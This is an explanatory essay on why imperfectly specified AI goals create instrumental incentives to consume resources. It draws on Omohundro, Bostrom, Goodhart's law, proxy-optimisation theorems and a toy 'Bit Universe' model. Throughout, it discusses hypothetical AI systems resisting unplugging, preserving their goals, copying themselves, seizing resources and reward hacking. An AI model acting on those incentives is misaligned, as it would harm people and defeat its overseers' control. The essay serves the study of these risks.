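# Why an imperfectly specified goal gives an AI system reasons to disrupt its environment

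## The argument and where it comes from

An AI system can do harm because of what its goal leaves out. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a superintelligent system, one that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, that is told to cure cancer by finding a process that removes cancerous cells from a human body without harming the human. The instruction protects the patient, but it does not rule out stealing resources, building so many robotic laboratories that they damage the biosphere, or kidnapping people as test subjects. Any of these might speed up the search, and the goal does not penalize them. Whoever gave the instruction presumably wanted a cure without these harms but did not include that in the goal.

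The case illustrates an argument in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The argument is that a system with an incomplete or mistaken goal has reasons to change, consume or dismantle whatever the goal fails to protect, because those things are useful for achieving the goal. The people who developed the argument were mostly writing about hypothetical machines far more capable than any that existed at the time.

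### Goals, utility and resources

In this literature, a goal is a standard by which a system ranks the outcomes of its actions. The word doesn't imply feeling or desire. Researchers often write a goal as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for better. A system needs these numbers as soon as it has two aims. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk from March 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) imagines a machine that should play both chess and checkers. Before each action, the machine has to weigh one game against the other, and a utility function determines how much each counts.

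To maximise is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. For an action a,

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes s, U(s) is the utility of an outcome, and P(s | a) is its probability given the action. The probabilities come from the system's world-model, its internal representation of how the world is and how it responds to actions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cancer system's goal scores a cure as 1 and anything else as 0. A plan that stays inside one hospital laboratory has a 60 percent chance of success, so its expected utility is 0.6. A plan that turns a region's farmland and power stations over to research has a 90 percent chance and comes out at 0.9. A maximiser takes the farmland. The people who ate from it appear nowhere in the sum.

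An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. The cancer system's final goal is the cure, and getting the farmland is an instrumental goal. An instrumental incentive is a reason to do something because it serves a goal. Many such incentives concern resources, which are anything that widens the set of actions open to an agent, including matter, energy, computing power and access. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model of agents that seize resources. They count technology as a resource too, since a technique for converting one material into another makes new actions possible.

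True utility is a function that ranks states of the world as the people concerned would rank them. A proxy goal is the goal a system actually has, whether its designers wrote it or the system learned it, and it only partly matches true utility. Misspecification is any gap between the two, whether an omission, a wrong weighting or a wrongly defined concept. An attribute is one feature of the world that people value, such as clean air or privacy. Disruption means changing, consuming or dismantling parts of the environment that others value, as a means to a goal.

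### The premises

With these terms the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The proxy goal omits or misdefines something that people value.
2. The system is capable, and it picks actions by their expected effect on the proxy goal.
3. What the goal omits competes with what the goal mentions, or the system can convert the one into the other.
4. Nothing else in the system holds it back.
5. So the system has a reason to disrupt what the goal omits.

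Premise 1 is almost always true and, on its own, almost always harmless. A thermostat's goal, for example, omits everything except the temperature of a room, yet thermostats are not dangerous. The danger arises when a system can also form plans across the wider world and rank them by their results, which is what premise 2 adds. An ordinary chess program does not meet premise 2, because it compares only legal moves on a board. Omohundro's version of the argument features a chess-playing robot, however, and readers have taken it for a claim about existing software. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), from the Utrecht University project Responsible Intelligent Systems, summarised it as a thesis about "AIs of the kind we already have". Omohundro restricted his claim to sufficiently powerful systems, but he also told his audience that it covered every system they had been discussing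 at the conference, which made the misreading more likely.

Omohundro thought that capable AI systems would become maximisers over time. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ever improving its position by its own standards. Rivals can exploit such an agent, and a system able to inspect and modify itself would have reason to remove the flaw. In the limit, he argued, it would behave as a rational economic agent. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is more cautious about a related flaw, incoherent beliefs. A clever bookmaker can drain money from an agent whose probabilities do not add up, but an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little and saves effort. It therefore seems safer to read premise 2 as a description of some possible systems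 than as something intelligence guarantees.

Premise 3 depends on the state of technology as well as on the goal. Farms compete with laboratories for land today. A mountain range does not obviously compete with a cancer laboratory, and a system with present-day tools would have no reason to disturb it. Bostrom expects this to change, because with mature technology, basic resources such as matter and free energy could serve almost any goal. On this view, a system would have uses for more of its environment as its technology improved.

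Premise 4 covers anything that might keep a system from having a reason to do what would help its goal: another term in the goal, a fixed rule, or a disposition to defer to people. It does not cover fear of punishment. A system that leaves the farmland alone because its owners would otherwise switch it off is still ranking actions by their effect on its goal, and its restraint lasts only as long as they can switch it off. Bostrom's example is a machine whose final goal is to calculate digits of pi. It may cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yields more digits, and stop once destroying people would yield more.

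Understanding what people meant does not by itself restrain an AI system. Soares compares such a system to humans who learn about evolution. Natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, but people who learn this do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. A machine could likewise work out exactly what its programmers had hoped for and have no motive to bring it about, unless its designers had built that motive in.

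The conclusion is about incentives and does not forecast behaviour, because other reasons can outweigh an incentive. Bostrom notes that an agent may find that new resources are not worth what it would take to get them, or that rivals already hold them, and that even an agent that recognises an instrumental reason may act on it in unforeseen ways. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare this with playing chess against a much stronger program. A human opponent cannot predict the program's next move but can predict with great confidence who will win. The comparison supports only broad predictions, such as "it will gather resources", and only for a system that meets premise 2.

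No step in the argument assumes malice. When the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which premise Caplan denied, he argued that people consist of atoms a machine could use, so leaving them alive means giving up that use. Caplan granted in reply that AIs are not "automatically nice".

### From Minsky to the 2014 agenda

One early version of the argument concerns a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, citing Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, write that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky speculated that such a machine might consume the Earth to build supercomputers for the search. This attribution is second-hand, and the Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly" began with him. The goal does not mention the physical world,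 but pursuing it still takes matter because the search for a proof runs on hardware.

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the now-familiar paperclip example. A superintelligence could have an arbitrary final goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to alter it. If a well-meaning team made a big enough mistake in the goal system, the machine might transform first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It would resist a change of goal because an agent that wants X judges its options by how much X they produce, and turning itself into an agent that wants Y would normally produce less X. Bostrom also saw reason for hope in this, since a machine that began with a friendly goal would keep it for the same reason. He also described a subtler failure, a "false utopia" that looks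 desirable beforehand but turns out to have permanently lost something essential to human flourishing.

The paperclip story left open whether only odd goals were dangerous. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that the danger was general. His chess robot has about as harmless a goal as one could pick, but he predicted that unless its makers designed it very carefully, it would resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. He reached each prediction by considering what would lead to more or better chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so it has reason to resist anyone who tries to unplug it. It would play better with a better algorithm, so it also has reason to improve itself, while protecting its utility function from even small errors that would misdirect everything it did afterward. The resources he listed were space, time,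 free energy and matter, and he held that having more of them helps with almost any goal.

Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. This definition allows for a remedy, but he doubted the obvious ones. He suggested that a system forbidden to modify its own code may build a separate agent to run the modified version. He acknowledged exceptions to the drive to preserve a goal. For example, an agent might add a desire for retribution to its utility function, at some disadvantage to itself, so that rivals will believe its threats.

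Yudkowsky (2008) contributed a chapter to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press volume. In much of the draft he had circulated earlier (Yudkowsky, 2006), he warned against imagining AI systems as people. He argued that humans occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds, so asking "what would I do in its place?" produces an answer that feels like a prediction but is worth very little. This is a reason to doubt both hopes that AI will be spontaneously kind and fears that it will be spontaneously hateful. He thought the most obvious route to catastrophe was for researchers to build a system they do not deeply understand and mistakenly assume it will be friendly, much as early AI researchers assumed that their programs would be intelligent.

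Bostrom then split the argument into two theses in his 2012 paper. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends. The thesis supports premises 1 and 4 because, if it holds, becoming more intelligent will not by itself lead a system to correct a bad goal.

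Bostrom defends the thesis against the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is right and be moved by it. He first draws on David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot motivate action without some desire. But he does not want the thesis to depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them, or might be very intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. And even if there are objective moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, an agent could be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

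This defence works largely because the thesis claims so little. It concerns which combinations are possible, and Bostrom says outright that it does not settle how easy any of them would be to build. A critic can accept the thesis and still think that the systems people actually make will tend to have decent goals. To establish premise 1 in a case that matters, someone has to show that the design methods people actually use leave gaps in the goals they specify.

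Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis extends Omohundro's idea. He argues that certain instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and many people share instrumental goals, such as filing a tax return, that nobody has an urge to pursue.

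By 2014 the argument had become the starting point of a research programme. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) conclude that superintelligent agents would by default have incentives to acquire the resources humanity now uses, because nearly all goals are easier to achieve with more resources. This does not depend on a human lust for power, which they see no reason to expect in artificial agents. They add that such agents would not automatically acquire fairness or compassion. The technical problems they draw from this include how to state a beneficial goal formally and ontology identification, which means finding what the goal refers to inside a machine's model of physics.

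### Two neighbouring problems

Misuse is a different danger from misspecification. When a person uses an AI system to hurt others, the system may have exactly the goal that person wanted. Bostrom distinguished the two dangers in 2003, writing that creators might deliberately build a superintelligence to serve only themselves, or that a well-meaning team might make a mistake in designing its goals. Restricting who may use a system addresses the first danger but not the second. Both can occur together, since a selfish owner can also write a goal that leaves out something the owner cares about.

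Harm from incompetence decreases as a system improves. A medical system that misreads scans, for example, does less harm as it gets better at reading them. In the argument from misspecification, the system is already good at its task, and greater skill makes matters worse because, as Bostrom observes, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the instrumental reasons it has. Soares cites a small real example, a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that searches by variation and selection, to evolve a circuit that oscillates. The algorithm repurposed the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. The search did no damage and involved no plan, but it succeeded by the measure it had, using a part of the room that its designers had not considered.

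## What happens to things the goal leaves out

A goal that omits something people value (premise 1) does harm when the omitted thing competes with what the goal mentions (premise 3). The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the typical result in a short online comment, *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, he wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. He likened this to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which people get what they ask for and not what they want.

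An AI system gives no weight to a variable that its objective omits, so it will accept any change in that variable for even a small gain in the objective. Suppose a program sets the speed of a delivery fleet, and its objective is to minimise delivery time. If driving at 100 kilometres an hour instead of 90 saves one second, the program chooses 100, however much extra fuel the vans burn. It chooses 110 over 100 for the same reason, and so on up to the vans' top speed. If the designers add the cost of fuel to the objective, the program stops raising the speed when the time saved is no longer worth the extra fuel.

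Russell's qualifier "often" is needed because some omitted variables don't affect the objective. The objective also omits the colour of the vans, but repainting them saves no time, so the program has no reason to do it. An omitted variable goes to an extreme only if moving it in that direction keeps improving performance on the objective.

Giving the system a modest goal may not help. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of a talk by Soares, gives the example of the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which has to fill a cauldron. The broom's goal scores 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one. The goal leaves out other things that matter to the person who enchanted the broom, who would score a flooded workshop at −10 and somebody's death at −1,000,000. The broom maximises its expected score,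 so it may keep adding water even when it is 99.9 percent sure that the cauldron is full. Another bucket might raise that probability slightly, and the goal has no penalty for flooding the workshop.

### A model of an incomplete goal

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this pattern mathematically. It represents a state of the world as a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute that people value. True utility U(s) rises whenever any attribute rises.

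A feasibility constraint, F(s) ≤ 0, represents limits such as finite land, money or attention. F rises in every attribute, so more of one leaves less room for the others. Each attribute i also has a minimum value, bᵢ.

The designer gives the system a proxy goal, which is the system's only connection to true utility. The proxy depends on only J of the L attributes and increases with each of those J. The system then moves the world continuously through feasible states and, in the long run, raises the proxy score as high as the constraint allows.

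By Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. Suppose the final state left an omitted attribute, say clean air, slightly above its floor. Lowering clean air a little would free some room, because F rises in every attribute. The system could use that room to raise a mentioned attribute, say factory output, which would raise the proxy score. So the supposed final state did not have the highest proxy score. This proof holds at any rate of exchange between the two attributes, so the system would give up a great deal of clean air for a tiny increase in output.

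Driving an omitted feature to its minimum need not be a disaster, however. If the air is still breathable at its worst, the outcome Theorem 1 describes is only a nuisance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state may not even be suboptimal.

Theorem 2 identifies when the loss has no limit. Its condition is that, for every level of true utility u, however low, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This condition holds if and only if, for every u, every incomplete proxy of the kind described and every omitted attribute, full optimisation of the proxy brings true utility down to u or below when the floor of that attribute is low enough.

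The proof that compactness leads to loss uses a second trade between attributes. If the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, one state in it has the highest proxy score. If the floor on the omitted attribute is low enough, the system can lower that attribute slightly from this state and raise a mentioned one, reaching a feasible state with a higher proxy score than any in the set. A system that fully optimises the proxy must therefore leave the set, and every feasible state outside it has utility below u. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy and a path along which the world keeps returning to states with utility of at least u.

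Compactness rules out cases like this invented one with two attributes. Suppose A + D can be at most 10, utility is A + D, and the proxy is A alone. The system gives up one unit of D for each unit of A it gains, so utility stays at 10 however far D falls. People lose nothing because they value another unit of A as much as a unit of D, however much A they already have.

Most things people value are not like that. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

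(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂F/∂sᵢ)

which is the utility gained per unit of room used. Their Proposition 1 gives three conditions that together guarantee compactness. The sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the attribute grows, and it tends to zero. Utility and the constraint are both sums of separate terms, one per attribute. And each further unit of any attribute takes up at least some fixed amount of room.

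If the limit A + D ≤ 10 stays the same but utility becomes 2 − 2^(−A) − 2^(−D), each unit of an attribute adds half as much utility as the one before. Utility is about 1.75 at A = 2 and D = 8, and reaches its maximum of 1.94 when both are 5. A system that maximises A pushes D to its floor. Utility then ends at about 1 if the floor is 0, −30 if it is −5, and about −1,022 if it is −10. The system gains units of A that add almost no utility, and each unit of D it gives up for them removes twice as much utility as the one before.

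### A recommendation system in numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that chooses what users of an online platform see. Its designers value four attributes: advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is A + B + C + D. User attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and engagement quality is harder but possible, so the designers use A + B as the proxy. The platform starts with a chronological or random ranking, which leaves diversity and well-being high.

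In this invented example, every floor is 0 and the starting state is (1, 1, 7, 7). If the system raises A and B together while C and D fall together, the world passes through states like these.

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) | 6 | 18.8 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6.5, 6.5, 2.8, 2.8) | 13 | 18.6 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
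| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first because the platform has plenty of diversity and very little revenue. Trading diversity for revenue benefits people until all four attributes reach 5, the best state available. After that, the same kind of trade hurts them, although a manager who watched only the proxy score would see improvement throughout. By the time the proxy score reaches 14, the whole gain is lost. The last step adds about 1 percent to the proxy and takes nearly 2 points off true utility, because the final units of diversity and well-being take up so little room that giving them up frees almost none.

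The size of the harm depends on details not included in the general argument. In this example, people end up about 12 percent worse off than they began, and lower floors would not increase the loss. Because the constraint is a sum of squares, pushing an attribute below zero uses up resources, and a diversity of −1 takes up as much room as a diversity of 1. The example therefore illustrates the rise and fall but not the unlimited loss of Theorem 2, which requires a world where making an omitted attribute worse keeps freeing resources.

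If the designers could also measure diversity, the proxy's optimum would be about (5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0). Utility there is 17.3, short of the best state but better than the start. If the platform had started at (5, 5, 5, 5), however, any increase in A + B would have done harm from the first step. An incomplete goal can therefore leave people better off than no optimisation would. It is most dangerous when things are already going well and the omitted attributes could fall a long way.

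### Complements, slack and stopping early

The model assumes that lowering an omitted attribute always makes it possible to raise a mentioned one, but sometimes the mentioned attribute depends on the omitted one. For example, bored or unhappy users leave, and a platform without users earns nothing. If neither revenue nor engagement can exceed twice the level of diversity or of well-being, the proxy's optimum moves to about 6.3 each for revenue and engagement and 3.2 each for diversity and well-being, where true utility is 19. The system then has an instrumental reason to keep its users fairly content.

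The most serious weakness in the step from omission to harm is that much of what people value does support other things they value. But this only partly protects what the goal leaves out. The system keeps well-being at 3.2, where it earns the most, rather than at the 5 people would choose. If it finds a way to earn revenue that does not depend on contented users, it has no reason to keep well-being even at 3.2. Similarly, the cancer system from Soares's example would look after the farmers who feed its laboratory staff only until it no longer needed the staff.

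Unused resources can also postpone the conflict. From a starting state of (1, 1, 3, 3), the squares sum to 20 of the permitted 100. The system could raise A and B to 6.4 each without reducing diversity or well-being, and true utility would rise from 8 to 18.8. After that, further gains would have to come from C and D. Even full optimisation, which ends at 14.1, would leave people better off than they were at the start. But a maximiser has no reason to leave resources unused, so they only delay the trade-off. The basic model also doesn't require the system to use them first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that in the worst case it could destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one, and the best policy would then be to switch it off at once.

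Halting the system early, when the proxy score reached 10, would work perfectly in the recommendation example. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund et al., 2026) proves a general result of this kind, called Goldilocks' Law. However little information about people's values goes into a proxy, some proxy will improve on the present state of affairs if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper also argues that a sufficiently capable agent would need an astronomical amount of that information to avoid catastrophe.

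It is hard to know when to stop optimising, because the proxy score doesn't show that anything has changed at 10. Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. That would require a formal statement of true utility, and the proxy was needed because no such statement existed. They conclude that developers should limit optimisation on principle, with a margin of safety. Their argument is strongest for harms that are sudden or permanent. If the harm is gradual and reversible, a platform's managers could survey users every month and change course when well-being fell. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies likewise include letting people revise the proxy at regular intervals.

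### Goodhart's law

Economists described a related problem long before AI researchers did. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, in the context of monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. Most people now quote Goodhart's law in the wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law covers more than goals that leave things out when resources are scarce. A measure can also fail because it contains errors, and optimisation favours the options that those errors overrate.

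*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example that involves no scarce resource. A language model has three possible answers to a question, and it gives the first two 49 percent of the time each and the third 2 percent of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed scoring rule rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The rule ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks reliable in ordinary use.

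The system could also draw several answers and keep the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n sampling. With a single draw, acceptability averages 0.74. With four draws it rises to 0.84, because the good common answer usually scores highest. With a hundred draws, the average drops to 0.47, because the rare third answer appears at least once 87 percent of the time and always scores highest when it does. As on the recommendation platform, more optimisation improves results at first and then makes them worse.

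The harm from optimising an imperfect goal depends on how rare its large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the specified goal, or proxy, as true utility plus an error, and study how well the proxy correlates with true utility among the options that score highest on it. If true utility and the error are both normally distributed, very large errors are extremely rare, and the correlation weakens very slowly as selection gets stricter. If the error has a thick tail, so that very large errors are more common than very good options, the correlation can turn negative, and stricter selection then does harm. They call it weak Goodhart when further optimisation is useless and strong Goodhart when it is harmful.

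How selectively a proxy can safely be used depends heavily on whether its errors are thick-tailed or normal. If the errors are thick-tailed, their rule of thumb is that nobody should use a proxy with a 0.99 overall correlation with true utility to select fewer than the top 14 percent of options. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, their rough threshold for the same 0.99 proxy is about one option in 50 billion. They suspect that thick tails are common where an algorithm changes the environment it operates in, as when a recommendation system changes its users' tastes. Their evidence is a very simplified simulation, so this remains a conjecture about real systems.

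Most of those results assume that the error is independent of true utility. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. When true utility and the error are both normally distributed and true utility varies more, dependence between them does little harm. The proxy loses its correlation with true utility at the highest proxy values, but true utility keeps rising, an outcome they call benign. In another case, large errors coincide with low true utility, and full optimisation drives true utility to its minimum.

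Scarcity creates that kind of harmful link. On the recommendation platform, the proxy overstates true utility by the amount that C and D fall, and the constraint forces C and D down as A + B approaches its maximum. So the argument from omission depends on competition for resources and on how low the omitted attributes can fall, not on extremely large errors.

### Whether over-optimisation must occur

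Two 2026 papers differ on how general the decline is, though both cite the same work by Khalaf and colleagues. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports, based on this work, that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods, such as best-of-n sampling. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes the work as identifying several possible outcomes under different conditions, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

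An inaccurate goal leads to harm only if its errors favour something worse. *Optimizing the Score* gives the example of a proxy that overrates every option by the same amount. It still ranks the options correctly, so optimising it does no harm. Some errors even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that training can stall for an arbitrarily long time on mediocre outputs, and that a proxy which wrongly gives those outputs a low score can speed up progress towards good ones.

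There is firmer ground for a limit on how much good a proxy can do. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and then score new answers. They let K measure how far optimisation moves a system away from its original behaviour, M the number of comparisons in the data, p the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt, and σ the spread of true quality. In their model, the average gain in true quality is at most

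σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The second term caps the gain however hard anyone optimises, and that limit grows very slowly with the data. If p is 1, 3,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most about 4.2σ, and 300,000 comparisons raise the limit only to about 5.2σ. In experiments where a large model stood in for human judges, the predicted form fitted the results closely. The bound shows only that optimisation cannot raise the limit once K passes the cap, not that quality then falls. According to Aouad and colleagues, though, Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that true quality first rose roughly with √K and then declined.

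Economists have a milder version of the omission argument, which requires no collapse. In 1991 Holmström and Milgrom showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this to AI systems that divide limited effort among many aspects of quality. The agent in the paper gives some weight to what its designers want and some to what the evaluation rewards. Suppose two aspects are equally valuable, but the evaluation covers only one. If the two weights are equal and quality in each aspect grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts 80 percent of its effort into the measured aspect and 20 percent into the other, and total quality is about 5 percent below the ideal.

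In this example the agent puts too little effort into the omitted aspect, but still puts in some, because it keeps some concern for that aspect and the first units of effort there bring large gains. Where the first units bring smaller gains, the agent may put no effort into some aspects, even though it still gives them some weight. Wang and Huang's theorem shows that the result falls short of what the best possible division of effort would achieve, but doesn't show that it is worse than the situation before the agent arrived. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a harsher conclusion because their agent gives omitted attributes no weight.

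Wang and Huang also argue that omissions multiply as AI systems gain tools. Each tool adds at least one thing that can go well or badly, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 of these things and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A team that checks five per tool would cover at most 91 percent of them with 10 tools and 10 percent with 100. Counting every interaction separately probably exaggerates the problem, since one check can often cover many interactions. But the figures still give a reason to expect that an evaluation that is nearly complete for a system that only answers questions will leave out much more when the system can act.

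## Why an indifferent agent uses up other people's resources

The recommendation platform could not raise revenue for long without cutting into something else its designers valued, because everything they valued drew on the same attention and screen space. A powerful AI system might have more resources to choose from, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude from their mathematical model that an agent with no stake in a region will generally take resources from it anyway, unless taking them would use up more than it gains. They built the model partly to test the hope that an AI system whose goal gives no weight to what happens on Earth would do its work elsewhere and leave people alone.

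### Regions, actions and resources

The model divides the universe into n regions. At each time step, region i is in state sᵢ, and the agent chooses one action for each region. That action and the region's current state determine its next state.

The agent also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there. An action may use up its resources, return them or produce new ones, and any returned or new resources go into the pool for the next step. Regions influence one another only through this pool. The model can represent space travel, for example, by giving actions in a distant region no effect until the agent has gathered and spent the resources it needs to get there.

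A strategy is a complete plan of actions and allocations, and the agent scores it by the state in which the universe ends up:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent picks whichever feasible strategy gives the highest total. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same for every state of that region. A town there could thrive or burn down without changing the agent's score, so the agent has only instrumental reasons to act in the region.

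A null action produces no new resources, but it can still change a region a great deal. For example, demolishing a town and salvaging nothing would be a null action. A non-null action adds resources to the pool. A cheap lunch is a series of actions in one region that returns whatever it borrows from the pool at every step and yields something extra at some step. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs nothing from the pool.

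Cheap lunches represent projects that return the resources they use. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make and later return it. But their definition requires every time step to return what it used, so solar panels fit only if a single step covers both building them and recovering the energy that went into them.

### The three theorems

Theorem 1 applies to an agent that has an optimal strategy and is indifferent to region i. If region i offers a cheap lunch that needs only resources the strategy isn't using elsewhere, then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action there. The proof adds the cheap lunch to the original strategy. The lunch never shrinks the pool of resources, so the agent can still do everything it planned in the other regions, and they end in the same states. What happens in region i doesn't affect the score,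 so the new strategy is also optimal.

A tie is a weak result, because an agent that broke ties in favour of leaving things alone would never touch the region. Theorem 2 gives a stronger result whenever the resources are useful. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from region i. If a cheap lunch in region i supplies what the agent needs for a plan elsewhere that is worth more than u, every optimal strategy for an indifferent agent includes a non-null action in region i. A strategy that takes only null actions there gains no resources from the region, so it earns at most u elsewhere, while using the cheap lunch to carry out the plan earns more than u. Region i adds the same constant to both scores, so the strategy with the cheap lunch scores higher overall.

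Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that is not indifferent. Let Δ be the gap between the agent's best and worst possible scores for region i. Every optimal strategy still includes a non-null action in region i if the plan for the other regions is worth more than u + Δ. Even if the agent ruins region i by its own standards, it loses at most Δ there and gains more than that in the other regions.

*New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, includes the main condition, that the resources must be worth more than those used to extract them. The theorems also don't establish how much the agent takes or how it takes it. An agent that put a few solar panels in an empty desert and touched nothing else in the region would satisfy all three. An agent that bought goods from the inhabitants at a fair price would too, since trade also adds to the pool.

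### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy example, the Bit Universe, to show an agent stripping a region almost completely. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X. It can also spend one unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. Its utility is a weighted sum of the number of 1s in each region at the end.

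In an invented example, an agent starts with no energy in a world of two regions with four bits each. Region a starts as 0000, and the agent gives it weight 1. People live in region h, which starts as 1111. If the agent leaves h alone, it has to burn two bits in region a to flip the other two, and it ends with a utility of 2. If it burns all of h, it can flip every bit in region a and reach a utility of 4, so an agent that gives h no weight burns all of it.

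If the agent gives weight w to each 1 in region h, leaving h alone is worth 2 + 4w, and stripping it is still worth 4. The agent therefore strips h when w is below 0.5 and spares it when w is above 0.5. Theorem 3 gives the same threshold, because u is 2, Δ is 4w and the plan elsewhere is worth 4, so the condition for stripping h is 4 > 2 + 4w. An agent with w at 0.4 still burns every bit in h, even though it values a 1 there almost half as much as a 1 in region a.

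Region h survives at higher weights only because its inhabitants and the agent happen to value the same thing. Suppose instead that the inhabitants like the pattern 1010 and h starts that way, while the agent still counts only 1s.

| Weight w | Agent's utility if it leaves h as 1010 | Agent's best utility | Final state of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 4 | XXXX |
| 0.75 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1X1X |
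| 2 | 6 | 9 | 1111 |

The pattern does not survive at any weight. With a low weight, the agent uses all of region h as fuel. With a medium weight, it keeps the 1s and burns the 0s, because the 0s add nothing to its score. With a high weight, it burns bits from region a to overwrite the 0s in h. In that last case, all of the agent's actions in h are null because it takes no resources from there, but it still destroys what the inhabitants valued.

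This holds more generally in the Bit Universe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that when h has any positive weight, an optimal strategy leaves at most one 0 in h. If two 0s were left, the agent could burn one and use the energy to flip the other.

What happens to a particular bit can also depend on unrelated regions. In another example, the agent burns a 1 in a low-weight region to flip a 0 in a high-weight one. If a third region of middling weight contains a spare 0, the agent burns that instead because it loses less value by doing so. The 1 survives, although the agent values it no more than before.

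### Limits of the model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call their model very simple and say the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that theorems of this kind show much about real agents. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also name three simplifications that matter here.

The model treats regions as separate, so nothing the agent does in region a can directly damage region h. This could make the model too optimistic, because in the real world heat and pollution spread, and an agent could make a place uninhabitable without taking anything from it. The model could also be too pessimistic, because people in region h might keep the agent's machines in region a running. Stripping h would then make the agent lose resources elsewhere, a loss that the definition of a cheap lunch leaves out.

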